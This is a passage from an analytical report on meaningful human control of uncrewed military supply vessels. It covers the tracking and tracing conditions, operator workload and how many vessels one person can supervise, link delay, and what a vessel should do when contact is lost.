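- If the commander cared more about staying hidden than about arriving on time, the vessel would take another route.

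Good results in trials do not prove tracking, which requires a vessel to respond to the relevant facts and to its commander's reasons. Software can give correct answers by relying on irrelevant features. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that distinguished wolves from huskies until researchers found that it was relying on snow in the background. A vessel's camera software might similarly learn to recognise fishing boats by the harbour behind them, and then miss one in the open sea.

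The second condition is **tracing**. What the system does must be traceable to at least one person who designed it or uses it. That person must be in a position to understand the system's capabilities and possible effects, and that others may justifiably hold them responsible. The person need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when the crash happens, but is responsible for having chosen to drink beforehand. Similarly, an officer who cannot reach a vessel may be responsible for having sent it.

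The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose the programmers know the software confuses tugs and barges, but assume commanders will allow for it. The commanders accept responsibility for the voyage, but think the software can handle any traffic. Each group has only half of what tracing requires, so the vessel is outside meaningful human control even though nobody intended harm.

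### Objections

One objection is that the account is too permissive because it does not specify whose reasons the system must track. A system could pass by tracking the reasons of designers or lawmakers instead of the operator's. For example, a manufacturer might program a vessel to stay in port during rough weather. A commander who wants to send blood to wounded soldiers, and would accept losing the vessel, cannot override this restriction. The vessel is tracking a sensible human reason, but the commander has no control over the vessel. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people have to decide whose reasons count in each context. In an armed force, that depends largely on the chain of command, and philosophy alone cannot settle it.

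The account also allows for meaningful human control over immoral acts. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack may satisfy both conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this because they meant the conditions to test only for control, not whether an act is right.

Other critics think the whole approach is misdirected. Merel Ekelhof, who studies military decision-making, argues that armed forces distribute control among many people, who often have no direct link to the weapon. Ilse Verdiesen and colleagues find the usual focus on one operator and one machine too narrow. They would examine the technology, the people using it and the institutions above them before, during and after use. The engineer Mary Cummings doubts that human control is the right aim, because people make mistakes with automation and machines outperform them at some tasks. She would rather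 certify that a system performs well enough. Calvert replies that a certifier is also a person in the chain, so certification can help satisfy the tracing condition. That seems right, but nobody has yet established how engineers should test such a system or how well it must perform.

The most awkward objection for military buyers comes from Albrecht and colleagues, who argue that people remove the crew to gain speed or safety, then lose much of that gain if a qualified person has to take part in every important decision. The objection has less force for a slow cargo boat than for a missile defence system, because an operator has minutes to think about a crossing freighter and the crew stays out of danger either way. It still applies to buyers who hope to need fewer trained mariners.

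### Attempts to make it measurable

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini have proposed rules that match the required control to the situation. Calvert describes three main forms in their scheme. In "boxed" autonomy, people keep the system within preset limits. In "supervised" autonomy, they monitor it throughout and intervene when necessary. In "denied" autonomy, a person controls every critical event. For a supply vessel, a navy could require boxed autonomy in the open ocean, supervised autonomy in a strait, and denied autonomy beside a beach with soldiers in the water. This would let an inspector check whether people followed the rule.

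Calvert and colleagues have also devised a score for tracing in automated driving, which rates how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. Tracing requires one person to have both understanding and responsibility, so averaging the ratings across people can mislead. Suppose a programmer scores 0.9 for understanding the system and 0.2 for accepting responsibility, while a commander scores 0.2 and 0.9. Each quality averages 0.55, which looks tolerable even though neither person scores well on both. A better measure takes each person's lower score and then the highest of those, which here is only 0.2.

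In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) measured people's sense of control over a partly automated car. They put 24 drivers in a simulator. In each of eight automated trials, the car failed without warning to detect a motorcyclist and steered towards a collision, which the driver had to prevent. After each trial, the drivers rated from 1 to 10 how much they had felt in control, how responsible they had felt, and how well they thought the car had understood their intentions. The more the driver and the automation steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car had understood them.

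The experiment shows that researchers can link such feelings to physical measurements, but it is far from providing a test for ships. The drivers held the wheel, knew that the system might fail, and met a failure in every automated trial, each of which lasted less than two minutes. An operator ashore may go weeks without a failure. People can also feel in control when they are not. George and colleagues treat their results as preliminary evidence for the method.

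### What writers on shipping have made of it

*Design for Unmanned Operations* (van den Broek, 2019), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, distinguishes what a ship can handle from what people authorise it to handle alone. Both depend on the surroundings. The same ship may handle the Atlantic easily and an archipelago badly. People rely on a ship too much when they authorise it to do more than it can handle, and an operator can reduce its authority before it gets into trouble. If they authorise less than it can handle, some of the capability they paid for goes unused.

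On this view, engineers build meaningful control into the partnership between ship and operator. Each must be able to observe, predict and direct the other. The operator can sometimes help without taking over the steering. If the software cannot decide how to pass a group of boats, for example, a person can make that choice and leave the manoeuvre to the ship. If all else fails, the ship should enter a safe mode, much like the fallback state in the MASS Code.

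Albrecht and colleagues are less optimistic. They require an operator who takes a significant part in decisions and has the expertise to judge them, and they note that limited bandwidth at sea makes taking part difficult. An operator ashore also misses what a crew can hear and feel, such as an odd vibration in the hull. Albrecht and colleagues would still accept other forms of oversight where the ethical stakes are low and tests have shown that a ship is safe enough. Whether military cargo qualifies for this depends on what it is and who is waiting for it.

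Operators' understanding of the software matters for responsibility as well as safety. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) point out in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* that it is hard to hold operators accountable for decisions by software that they can neither understand nor explain.

### Four questions for a supply vessel

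No author or navy cited here has published a test of meaningful human control for uncrewed supply vessels. The four questions below are a synthesis of the cited literature and do not appear in it in this form.

1. Did an informed person authorise the voyage and its limits?
2. Is the vessel's behaviour predictable within those limits?
3. Can someone intervene in time or, if not, is there an acceptable default?
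4. Does an identifiable person answer for the result?

Making an informed decision to use an autonomous system requires detailed knowledge. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite, lists what a general should consider before using an autonomous weapon, including how much supervision the mission needs, whether staff could switch the system off immediately, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. These considerations also apply to an autonomous cargo vessel.

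The table applies the questions to four cases.

| Case | Informed authorisation | Predictable behaviour | Intervention or default | Someone answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator approves every course change without looking | Possibly | Possibly | Only on paper | In name |
| Silent vessel follows well-understood orders | Yes | Yes, if tests support it | Depends on the default | Yes, whoever gave the orders |
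| Supervised vessel whose software nobody on duty understands | Doubtful | Not to those on duty | Can stop it, but may not know when | Formally |
| Crewed ship on autopilot | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the officer on watch is alert | Yes, the master |

The first operator is in the loop in the strictest sense, and contributes almost nothing. Suppose that one in every 200 course changes proposed by the software is dangerous. If the operator approves all the good proposals and rejects a share *d* of the dangerous ones, the dangerous share of the manoeuvres that the vessel carries out is

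0.005(1 − *d*) / (1 − 0.005*d*)

An operator who catches 80% of the dangerous proposals reduces this share to about one in 1,000. One who catches 2% leaves it almost unchanged, at one in 204. An employer could measure *d* by inserting dangerous proposals into a simulator session. Without such a check, a log of approvals is not evidence that the operator evaluated the proposals. Albrecht and colleagues call approval without evaluation rubber stamping, and they warn that even experts tend to give a machine's advice too much weight.

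The silent vessel has nobody in or on the loop, yet it may do better on three of the four questions. Its weak point is its default action. Turning back may be acceptable if the cargo is spare parts, but much less so if it is the only drinking water for a unit on a dry island.

In the third case, the link works and an operator with a stop button is watching. However, the operator cannot tell an odd but sensible detour from the start of a failure. An engineer at the manufacturer might understand the software thoroughly and accept responsibility for it, which could satisfy the tracing condition. That is little help if the engineer is asleep when the vessel behaves oddly. The third question is therefore stricter than tracing alone, because it concerns people who can act in time.

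The crewed ship is a useful check on the other verdicts, since a test that failed all ordinary shipping would be too strict. Van den Broek notes that on large container ships in the open sea, nobody stands at the helm any more and the ship follows a stored route. Most people would still say that the crew controls it, because an officer keeps watch, knows what the autopilot does and does not do, and can take over within seconds. If the officer falls asleep, nobody is in control for the time being, even though there is a person aboard. Because of this danger, regulators require most merchant ships to carry an alarm that sounds when the officer on watch shows no sign of activity for several minutes.

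### Constant contact or orders in advance

People disagree most about the silent vessel. Some argue that control over a machine requires a person who stays in touch with it. For weapons, the philosopher Peter Asaro holds that a human must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack, and Article 36's rejection of mission parameters suggests a similar view. They worry that facts change after departure. If the unit on the island withdraws and the enemy takes the beach, a vessel following its orders will deliver two containers of ammunition to the enemy. A crew would probably notice that something was wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account requires a system to adapt when its commander's reasons change, but this vessel has tracked only the reasons its commander had when it sailed.

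Supporters of prior orders reply that control has never required constant contact. The legal scholar Mark Roorda argues that commanders can keep control of an autonomous weapon by following proper targeting procedures before they launch it. If they send it into conditions it cannot handle, they are to blame. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, make a related argument about software agents that carry out long series of actions. Checking every action would defeat the purpose of delegating, so people should first set rules, limits and conditions for calling a human, then inspect the results and revise the rules. A further argument applies in war, where a commander who orders radio silence to protect the cargo is exercising control.

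Neither Roorda's argument nor that of Baum and colleagues fully settles the case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can control something from a distance in space and time, but they doubt that existing procedures ensure that commanders understand the machines they send. Baum and colleagues point out that a human subordinate learns an organisation's purposes through training and conversation, and can be asked whether they have understood. People have to spell these purposes out for software. A vessel that is very good at avoiding freighters may still defeat the purpose of its voyage, for example by taking a safe detour that shows an enemy where the unit is hiding. Baum and colleagues also intend advance rules to work alongside human intervention. Their rules can require a vessel to contact a human when something unexpected happens, but it cannot do so if its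 links are jammed.

The disagreement depends on how likely it is that, while the vessel is out of contact, something will happen that it cannot detect and that would change the commander's mind. That chance is usually small during six hours of empty ocean, where carrying on would do little harm, but much greater on arrival at a contested beach, where a mistake could arm the enemy. The same vessel might therefore need no human contact for most of its route but need a person's confirmation before it lands. The Marine Corps requires its new ALPV to wait offshore, which would leave some time for that confirmation to arrive.

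## Can a person ashore supervise many vessels?

If a person has to confirm each landing, someone must be free when the vessel arrives and understand what is happening around it. That is easy to arrange for one vessel, but the US armed forces want dozens, and they will free up few trained mariners unless each operator can supervise several at once.

### Inside a remote operations centre

An operator ashore knows only what the vessel's sensors pick up and the link carries. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) traces how this information travels. The ship sends data to the centre, where screens and loudspeakers present them to the operator. The operator forms a picture of the situation, then sends commands to the ship or talks to other crews and the harbour. Any of these steps can fail. For instance, a screen may show old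 data without warning the operator.

A Japanese maritime college has built a simulator of such a centre to train future operators. Kato (2026), in *Study on Competency Requirements for Remote Operators of MASS*, shows a screen that displays the ship's actual course and speed beside the planned ones, along with the weather, the engine setting and the condition of the signal. The operator can ask to change who controls the ship, and must acknowledge such requests from others. The software raises an alert if another ship is less than 12 minutes from its closest approach and will pass too close, for example within 0.7 nautical miles ahead.

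The information on screen can change how an operator acts. Zhang and colleagues describe a Norwegian simulator test in which an operator handled an encounter first using only radar, then using radar and a camera with a narrow field of view. With the camera, the operator acted more cautiously, slowing down before turning sharply. The operator said a full view from the bridge would have allowed an earlier decision.

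ISO/TS 23860, an international specification of terms for autonomous ships, distinguishes four modes in which a remote centre can work. The descriptions below follow Neurohr and colleagues, with examples for supply vessels added.

| Mode | What the operator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic control | Gives instructions to the whole fleet | Tells all vessels to save fuel |
| Tactical control | Influences the decisions of one ship's software | Moves a waypoint or lowers the speed |
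| Direct control | Overrides the software and works the ship's controls | Steers the vessel onto a beach |
| Monitoring | Watches the ship and its surroundings for anything abnormal | Notices that an engine is overheating |

One person can give a strategic instruction to 24 vessels almost as easily as to one, but directly controlling a single vessel takes a person's full attention. The claim that one soldier can "control" many vessels may therefore be true if it refers to strategic instructions but false if it refers to direct control.

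Operators also have to pass vessels to each other, at the end of a watch or when a vessel nears its destination. The centre can switch the controls between consoles instantly, but the new operator still needs to learn about a fishing fleet ahead or a pump that has been running hot. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of research on teams, stresses that people build a shared understanding through communication and cannot simply transfer it. If the briefing takes three minutes per vessel, an operator with 24 vessels needs 72 minutes to hand them all over. Shorter watches keep operators fresher, but going from eight-hour to four-hour watches would raise the number of handovers on the example voyage from 16 to 33.

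### What the Pentagon has asked for

The Defense Innovation Unit wants one person to be able to control several of the Marine Corps' new ALPVs. Operators must be able to pass a craft to each other whether it is steering itself or under remote control. They must be able to give it new waypoints during the voyage or tell it to wait. The craft should be able to operate autonomously in congested waterways and ports, but a person must be able to steer it remotely, particularly for the first and last mile.

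For the Army's ARV-S, the Defense Innovation Unit wants a command system that can manage "dozens or more" vessels from several places. That figure is for the whole system, not for each operator. Neither call for proposals sets a maximum number of vessels per operator.

Some of the Army's own publicity goes further. In *Redefining logistics*, Jones (2025) imagines a single soldier commanding dozens of platforms on land, at sea and in the air, by giving each a mission and then turning to something else. Jones describes a demonstration where an official was impressed by "how one Soldier can control many USVs", but doesn't say how many or how well the soldiers did.

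The operator could be on a ship instead of ashore. In their Senate testimony, *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, Gassler and Trinque (2026) said that crewed ships would assure command and control of the Navy's uncrewed systems in the hardest combat conditions. A crewed ship nearby could have a better link than a headquarters in Hawaii, but its crew would also have to defend their own ship.

### Ten minutes to avoid a boat

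An operator matters when the software cannot decide how to avoid another vessel or is about to make a mistake. The time available then depends on how far away it detected the other vessel. Because the Earth is curved, the sighting range in nautical miles is about

2.08(√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ is the height of the camera and h₂ the height of the other vessel, both in metres. A camera 1 metre above the water can see the top of a 2-metre-high boat at 2.08(1 + 1.41), or about 5 miles. If the supply vessel is doing 12 knots and the boat is coming straight at it at 18, they close at 30 knots and meet in 10 minutes.

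Some of that time is unusable because waves often hide a boat barely above the horizon. The table assumes that the software detects the boat at 3.5 miles and that a signal takes two seconds each way. The operator then orders a 60-degree turn to starboard to miss the boat by half a mile. For that to work, the vessel must be on its new course by the time the boat is 1.26 miles away, about two and a half minutes before they would collide. The turn takes another half minute.

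| Step | Operator already watching this vessel | Operator busy with another vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Boat comes within detection range | 3 min | 3 min |
| Software estimates its course and raises an alert | 30 s | 30 s |
| Signals travel ashore and back | 4 s | 4 s |
| Operator assesses the situation and decides | 20 s | 3 min |
| Vessel turns and gets clear | 3 min | 3 min |
| **Total** | **6 min 54 s** | **9 min 34 s** |
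| **Time to spare** | **3 min 6 s** | **26 s** |

The 20-second figure is optimistic. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) cites an early experiment on highly automated inland vessels, which suggested that takeovers would last longer even in simplified situations.

The three-minute figure comes from a survey of 47 master mariners, who are qualified to command merchant ships. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues asked them about being called to the bridge by a junior officer, and reported the answers in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*. In an emergency, the mariners said they needed 2.9 minutes on average to get there and understand the situation, and some said they needed as many as 10. Experience made almost no difference to their answers.

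These figures are from memory and include the walk to the bridge, so a remote operator might be quicker. But a captain arriving on the bridge can ask the junior officer what is going on, while a remote operator may have only an alert. Recalling their most stressful emergencies, 27 of the 37 captains rated the officer's handover as effective, but only 18 said the same of the bridge alarms.

A higher camera can detect boats much farther away. With a 9-metre mast, the vessel could detect the same small boat at up to about 9 miles, which gives 18 minutes' warning at the same closing speed. The ARV-S could carry such a mast, but an ALPV with one would no longer have a low profile. The ALPV's operators might never get the 12 minutes' warning that the Japanese simulator provides, unless the other boat was broadcasting its position. Large ships are less of a problem, since even a low camera can detect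 a freighter 25 metres high at about 12 miles.

### Link delay and the refuelling trial

Link delay uses only four seconds of the ten minutes above and would have to be very long to matter in open water. Kato's participants also tried steering with a 30-second delay. If signals took that long in each direction, the busy operator in the table would act half a minute too late.

Even a short delay can spoil a manoeuvre close to another object. On 11 August 2026, the Navy tested a way to refuel uncrewed boats off Virginia. A support ship, USNS *Vindicator*, towed a floating device that caught a remotely controlled T38 boat, passed it fuel and released it. Seapower Magazine's *Naval Warfare Center Showcases Unmanned Refueling at Sea* (2026) reports that the device made about 100 connections over several days and transferred 400 gallons during the event. But The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy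 Tests Out a System to Refuel USVs at Sea* reports that the programme's Spencer Holloway named delay in the control link during precise manoeuvring as one of the problems.

Neither account gives the length of the delay. A boat approaching a dock at 2 knots moves about 1 metre per second. If one second passes between the camera capturing an image and the rudder responding to the operator's correction, the boat will have moved about a metre from where the operator saw it. A wave may also have moved the dock. An operator who sees no immediate response may steer harder, and then have to correct the other way.

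A supply vessel faces much the same problem at a pier or beach, but its hull is heavier and people are nearby. A signal sent through a geostationary satellite, some 36,000 kilometres up, takes about a quarter of a second each way, plus processing time. An operator in Hawaii using such a link would therefore be at a disadvantage compared with someone on the beach who can see the vessel and has a direct radio link.

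Holloway's team eventually wants the boat to dock itself, which would take the delay out of the steering. The Army instead plans to have a remote operator steer the ARV-S on its final approach, the part of the voyage that requires the most precision. A person may judge a crowded beach better than software would, but the Army will have to keep the delay short.

Larger uncrewed vessels still need people to refuel them at sea. Barrett (2026) reports in *US destroyer practices at-sea drone refueling* that personnel had to board the uncrewed ship Seahawk when a destroyer refuelled it in September. A fleet that needs to refuel during a voyage would need crews on other ships as well as operators ashore.

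### Long watches

Reaction times also depend on what an operator has been doing for the past few hours. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest. The operator has to watch a machine that rarely fails, which people do badly, and then take over when a situation is too difficult for it. By then the operator may have lost some of the necessary skill through lack of practice.

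*Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface* (Arholm, 2019) summarises several of the experiments on this problem. In 1950, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock that occasionally skipped a second. Their performance fell sharply after half an hour. Mica Endsley later found that people who have only been monitoring a system drop "out of the loop". They are slow to realise that they need to step in, and perform worse once they do.

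More reliable software can make this worse, because people stop checking it. In a 2018 maritime study of 12 people, all but one of those without special training missed a failure that did not set off an alarm.

More recent evidence is somewhat more encouraging. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (2024), Veitch, Alsos and colleagues had 32 people supervise simulated vessels, which were ferries according to the experiment's published dataset. After 5 or 30 minutes of passive monitoring, each participant had to deal with a problem the software had detected, and then with one they had to notice themselves. The length of the wait affected their boredom but had only a minor effect on their performance. However, Mackworth's participants began to struggle at roughly 30 minutes, and an eight-hour watch is 16 times as long.

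### Experiments with several ships

The number of vessels had a clearer effect. Veitch and colleagues found that people performed worse with three vessels than with one. They also did worse when they had 20 seconds to act instead of 60, or when they had no decision support system.

Arholm divided 13 people with some navigation experience into groups that monitored one, three or six vessels. Those with three or six reported a higher workload and felt less aware of what was going on than those with one. The groups were very small, and they used the first version of a control centre at MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute. The results are a reason to doubt that centre's display, but they can't establish a general limit on how many vessels one person can supervise.

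*Study on Competency Requirements for Remote Operators of MASS* (Murai, 2026) reports a more favourable result from Japan. An experienced captain watched four vessels while wearing an eye tracker and heart monitor. Where the captain looked depended on how crowded the water was, but mental workload stayed stable. Because the experiment replayed recorded voyages, the captain didn't have to steer any of the ships out of trouble. Murai also lists a skill that crews aboard seldom need, combining readings that arrive with different delays. For example, the camera picture might be two seconds old and the radar picture five seconds old.

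MARIN's *Immersive A/B testing* (2026) compares two ways to organise the work in a Dutch naval simulation. The 12 professionals who took part operated a frigate accompanied by four USVs and had to deal with a suspicious vessel and an engine problem on one of the USVs. Six people spread over four places, including a technical analyst ashore, had a lower workload and performed better than four people in two places. The results are preliminary, and it is unclear how much of the improvement came from specialisation and how much from having two more people.

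Researchers also disagree about how much experience at sea remote operators need. The 16 deck officers in Kato's study considered it essential, and Kato suggests that operators who decide on evasive action may need more than five years of it. Veitch and colleagues compared navigators with video game players and found that neither group did better overall. An Army diver at the demonstration described by Jones said he had understood the system, including how to steer a vessel manually, by the second day.

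The disagreement is partly about different skills. A gamer can learn to use a console quickly and may react well to a simulated emergency, but that does not mean they would recognise a fishing boat's odd manoeuvre as a sign of nets in the water. Kato measured participants' opinions rather than their results, and the participants may have overrated the importance of their own profession's experience. If Kato is right, the armed forces' new fleets will draw on the same small pool of mariners they are supposed to relieve.

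### The fan-out formula

Roboticists use a simple formula for how many machines one person can look after:

vessels per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vessel can go without attention before it needs help. Interaction time is how long the operator then spends on it. While the operator attends to one vessel, the others must be able to operate unattended.

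In the open ocean, a vessel might need 5 minutes of attention after every 120 minutes alone, which gives 120/5 + 1 = 25 vessels per operator. In a busy strait, it might need 8 minutes after every 4 minutes alone, which gives 4/8 + 1 = 1.5, or in practice one vessel with some of the operator's time left over.

Zhang and colleagues mention a "six-ships concept", in which one person supervises up to six vessels in quiet open water and spends about ten minutes an hour on each. With 50 minutes of neglect and 10 of interaction, the formula gives six, which leaves the operator no spare time. Arholm describes a different schedule for six ships, with five minutes on each and then half an hour watching all of them, but found no account of how the project behind it had tested the number. Zhang and colleagues also report that current displays make it hard to monitor even one uncrewed vessel well.

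The basic formula leaves out the time needed to switch between vessels. If an operator needs 3 minutes to catch up after each switch, each interaction in the open ocean takes 8 minutes instead of 5, and the result falls from 25 vessels to 16. Better displays could recover some of that loss.

### Why averages mislead

If 24 supply vessels each need 1.5 hours of direct steering during a 133-hour voyage, they need 36 hours in total. The average load is 36/133, or 0.27 operators, so one person on duty would seem to be more than enough.

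That would nearly be true if the vessels needed help at random and independently of each other. Two or more would need steering at once about 3% of the time, and three or more about 0.2%. Two operators on duty could handle almost every case.

But vessels on a military operation are not independent. They may sail together because one ship brought all their cargo, and then wait for the same high tide or for darkness. A storm can slow them all, and a fault in their shared software can appear on every vessel at once. If all 24 arrive at the same time, the centre needs 24 operators to steer them in without delay. The last vessel would wait 34.5 hours with one operator and 7.5 hours with four.

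An emergency creates the same problem on a smaller scale. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control for road vehicles, cites the question of how many extra operators a centre needs when someone has to take over one vehicle in a group. If an operator with six vessels has to steer one of them, somebody else must watch the other five, or those five must run unsupervised. A centre therefore needs reserve operators, who will have little to do on most days.

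### Ways to reduce the peak

With staggered arrivals, one operator could bring in all 24 vessels over 36 hours if the beaches were usable throughout. But if vessels can land only during a three-hour period around each high tide, one operator can land only two per tide. High tides are typically about 12.4 hours apart, so the last pair would land 136 hours after the first. That is longer than the 96 hours that the new ALPV must be able to wait offshore. A second operator would cut the wait to 62 hours, provided that the beaches could take twice as many vessels per tide.

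A regular schedule also makes it easier for an enemy to predict arrivals, and a queue of vessels offshore may give away the position of the unit they are supplying.

Local pilots would avoid much of the queue. Merchant ships have long taken on pilots who know a particular harbour, and the Army has tried a remote version. In an April 2025 demonstration at Pearl Harbor, operators more than 5,000 miles away in Rhode Island controlled the vessels on their way in. They then transferred control to a local harbourmaster, who oversaw the lowering of the ramp and the unloading of an uncrewed ground vehicle. A local pilot has a shorter control link and can see the water in person.

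This works best if each destination has its own pilot. Twenty-four vessels bound for 24 beaches would need 24 trained people, although most of those places would need somebody to unload the cargo anyway. The remedy moves work from the centre to the front, where the pilot may be under fire or busy. The centre would still need enough operators to help if a few pilots were unavailable.

Better alerts could save operators time. An alert such as "fishing boat ahead, nets out, turn right within four minutes" is more useful than a buzzer. Veitch and colleagues' results support giving operators this kind of help. The system in *Foundation models on the bridge* uses AI models that interpret images to recognise hazards and choose a safe manoeuvre to follow until an operator is ready. Its developers hope it will let one person supervise several vessels, but they have evaluated it on only one.

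Alerts must also be rare. If each of 24 vessels raises one an hour and the operator needs three minutes for each, that is 72 minutes of work every hour. Designers can filter out minor alerts, but Endsley warns that too much filtering can leave operators without an overview of the situation. The software also can't alert operators to hazards it fails to detect, like the silent failure that most of the untrained participants missed in the 2018 study.

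A vessel can also slow down until someone is free. In the earlier example, the boat was 3.5 miles away when the software detected it, which left 7 minutes. If the supply vessel slowed at once from 12 knots to 3, it would have 10 minutes, long enough for a busy operator to finish the assessment. But it would turn away more slowly at that speed, and might need to accelerate again to get clear.

Slowing down works well in the open ocean, where a short delay matters little. In a strait, a vessel that slows unexpectedly may confuse the ships around it, and a 2-knot current would carry a stopped vessel a nautical mile in half an hour, so the software must be able to keep the vessel in a safe position. In a study of inland shipping for the Dutch government, MARIN concluded that a competent operator had to stay in the wheelhouse unless the vessel had a reliable fallback of this kind if the connection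 failed.

A vessel that waits near an enemy coast is also an easier target, and some cargo must arrive quickly. If five vessels need help and only two operators are free, someone has to decide whether to help a vessel carrying blood before one carrying ammunition. An operator may not know which unit needs its cargo most urgently, so the commander should set the order of priority before the vessels sail.

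## Control when contact is lost

Orders given before sailing matter even more when nobody ashore can reach the vessel. Merchant shipping treats a lost link as a fault, but in war it is normal, because the enemy wants the link to fail and a commander may switch it off on purpose.

### Why links fail

An enemy can jam a link by transmitting noise on its frequencies, which drowns out the signal. Satellites and ground stations can break down or come under attack. A link may also work but carry too little data for all the vessels that share it. The vessel's own side may order emissions control, because an enemy can locate a ship by its radio and radar transmissions. A vessel that stops transmitting can still receive, so headquarters can broadcast new orders but will not know whether they arrived.

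The US Navy ran into two of these problems in 2025. During an April test in California, Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, struggled to carry the data needed to control several uncrewed boats and flying drones at once. A Navy safety report also found fault with radios made by Silvus and a network system from Viasat. In August a worldwide Starlink outage left about two dozen uncrewed boats drifting off the Californian coast and halted their test for almost an hour. MarineLink's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report based partly on internal Navy documents, adds that intermittent Starlink faults, whose cause was not immediately clear, had disrupted other tests in the weeks before the outage.

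The Pentagon did not answer Reuters' questions about the August test, but its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said the department uses "multiple, robust, resilient systems" for its network. That may be true of the department as a whole, but it does not explain why so many boats depended on one service. Bryan Clark, an expert on autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Reuters that Starlink's benefits outweigh the risk of an outage. He is probably right about vessels that can operate on their own for an hour.

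A provider can also restrict a service that is working normally. On 14 October 2026, Ukrainian officials accused SpaceX of limiting fast-moving military terminals without warning. According to *Ukraine accuses SpaceX of crippling drone missions as ties with US worsen* (2026), one Ukrainian corps found that connections could drop for 10 to 20 seconds when drones flew at 110 to 120 kilometres per hour. Ukrainian officials said the limits ended on 24 October, but it remained unclear who had ordered them. Associated Press' *Ukraine Disputes Elon Musk's Claim That Its Military Violated Starlink's Terms* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the US government was responsible for changes to the military version of the service, while President Trump said he had not made the decision.

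A supply vessel at 12 knots moves at only 22 kilometres per hour, so that limit would not have affected it. But a provider could also restrict a service by area, and the commander might find out only when the link was lost. Tucker and Lawrence (2026) report in *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* that other armed forces have drawn the same lesson and are looking for alternatives to Starlink.

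A second communications link makes a vessel less likely to lose contact. The Defense Innovation Unit wants the new ALPV to have backup links both within and beyond line of sight. If two links each fail 1% of the time, independently of each other, both will be down at once for less than an hour a year. In war the failures would not be independent, because an enemy would try to jam both links. In mid-ocean the vessel is also too far from shore for line-of-sight radio, unless an aircraft or another ship relays the signal.

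Contact can also degrade gradually. Suppose that each of 24 vessels sends video at 2 megabits per second and a 1,000-bit position report once a minute. The video needs 48 megabits per second in total, but the reports need only 400 bits per second. If capacity collapses, the centre can still track every vessel and send new waypoints, though it can no longer steer any of them by camera. The MASS Code recommends ranking data in advance so that the most important messages are sent first, and a navy could do the same.

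### Six things a silent vessel can do

Lost-link behaviour is what a vessel is programmed to do when it loses contact with its operators. *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a simple version on a real uncrewed boat. The boat continues its mission if its camera detects nothing ahead, but if something appears, it stops until the control centre reconnects. This is cautious, but in a busy strait something is nearly always in view, so the boat might never get through.

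The table sets out the main options for the example voyage.

| Behaviour | What it protects | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Other ships, if the water is empty | The vessel drifts, or blocks a shipping lane in the strait |
| Loiter in a set area | The choice between delivering and turning back | It burns fuel, and an enemy has longer to find it |
| Return to port | The vessel and its cargo | The unit gets nothing, and a jammer can turn back a whole fleet |
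| Continue | The delivery, and radio silence | The orders may be out of date |
| Divert to another beach or port | The vessel, and perhaps the delivery | Nobody may be there to unload, or the enemy may hold that beach too |
| Sink itself | Secret equipment, and cargo the enemy could use | It cannot be undone if the link comes back |

Stopping when contact is lost can cause a collision, though engineers often make it the default because it looks like the safest choice. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) points out that if a remotely driven car brakes suddenly because its link has failed, the driver behind has no warning and may run into it. Ships follow each other at greater distances, but they also take much longer to stop. A boat that stops because its link has failed is just as much in the way as the stalled boat was in the July 2025 collision off California, which TRT World's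 *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China* also recounts. A lost link was not among the reported causes of that collision.

Turning back too soon wastes time. If a vessel waits *w* minutes before it turns back and the outage lasts *T* minutes, the vessel loses

2(*T* − *w*)

minutes, because it has to cover the same water again. With a 20-minute wait, a one-hour outage like the one in August 2025 would cost 80 minutes. With a two-hour wait it would cost nothing.

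Loitering also uses fuel that the vessel may need for the trip home. A vessel with exactly the 1,600-mile range that the Army requires reaches the island with just enough fuel to return. If it burns a third as much fuel per hour while loitering as it does at 12 knots, a day's wait will leave it out of fuel 96 miles short of port. The commander therefore has to load extra fuel or set a time at which the vessel stops waiting.

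The best behaviour also depends on why the link failed, which the vessel may not know. If its antenna is broken, it should perhaps go home for repairs. If a satellite network is down everywhere, it might as well carry on. If somebody nearby is jamming the link, the enemy may be close and another route would be safer. The vessel can look for the cause by testing its antenna and measuring the noise in its receiver, but even the Navy's staff could not immediately explain the faults of summer 2025.

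A sensible plan for lost contact would change with the stage of the voyage. The vessel could continue if it was crossing open ocean, leave a strait before doing anything else if it was in one, and wait well away from its destination island until someone confirmed the landing. If no one did, it would divert or return home while it still had enough fuel.

People ashore and on nearby friendly ships need to know this plan. In 24 hours at 12 knots, a vessel could travel 288 nautical miles in any direction, so searchers without the plan would have to cover about 260,000 square nautical miles. If they know the plan, they can search along one line. Aviation had the same problem earlier. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* notes that makers and operators of uncrewed aircraft used different procedures after losing contact, which made the aircraft less predictable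 to air traffic controllers. Common procedures would also help at sea, although an enemy who learned them could predict the vessel's movements too.

### The captain under radio silence

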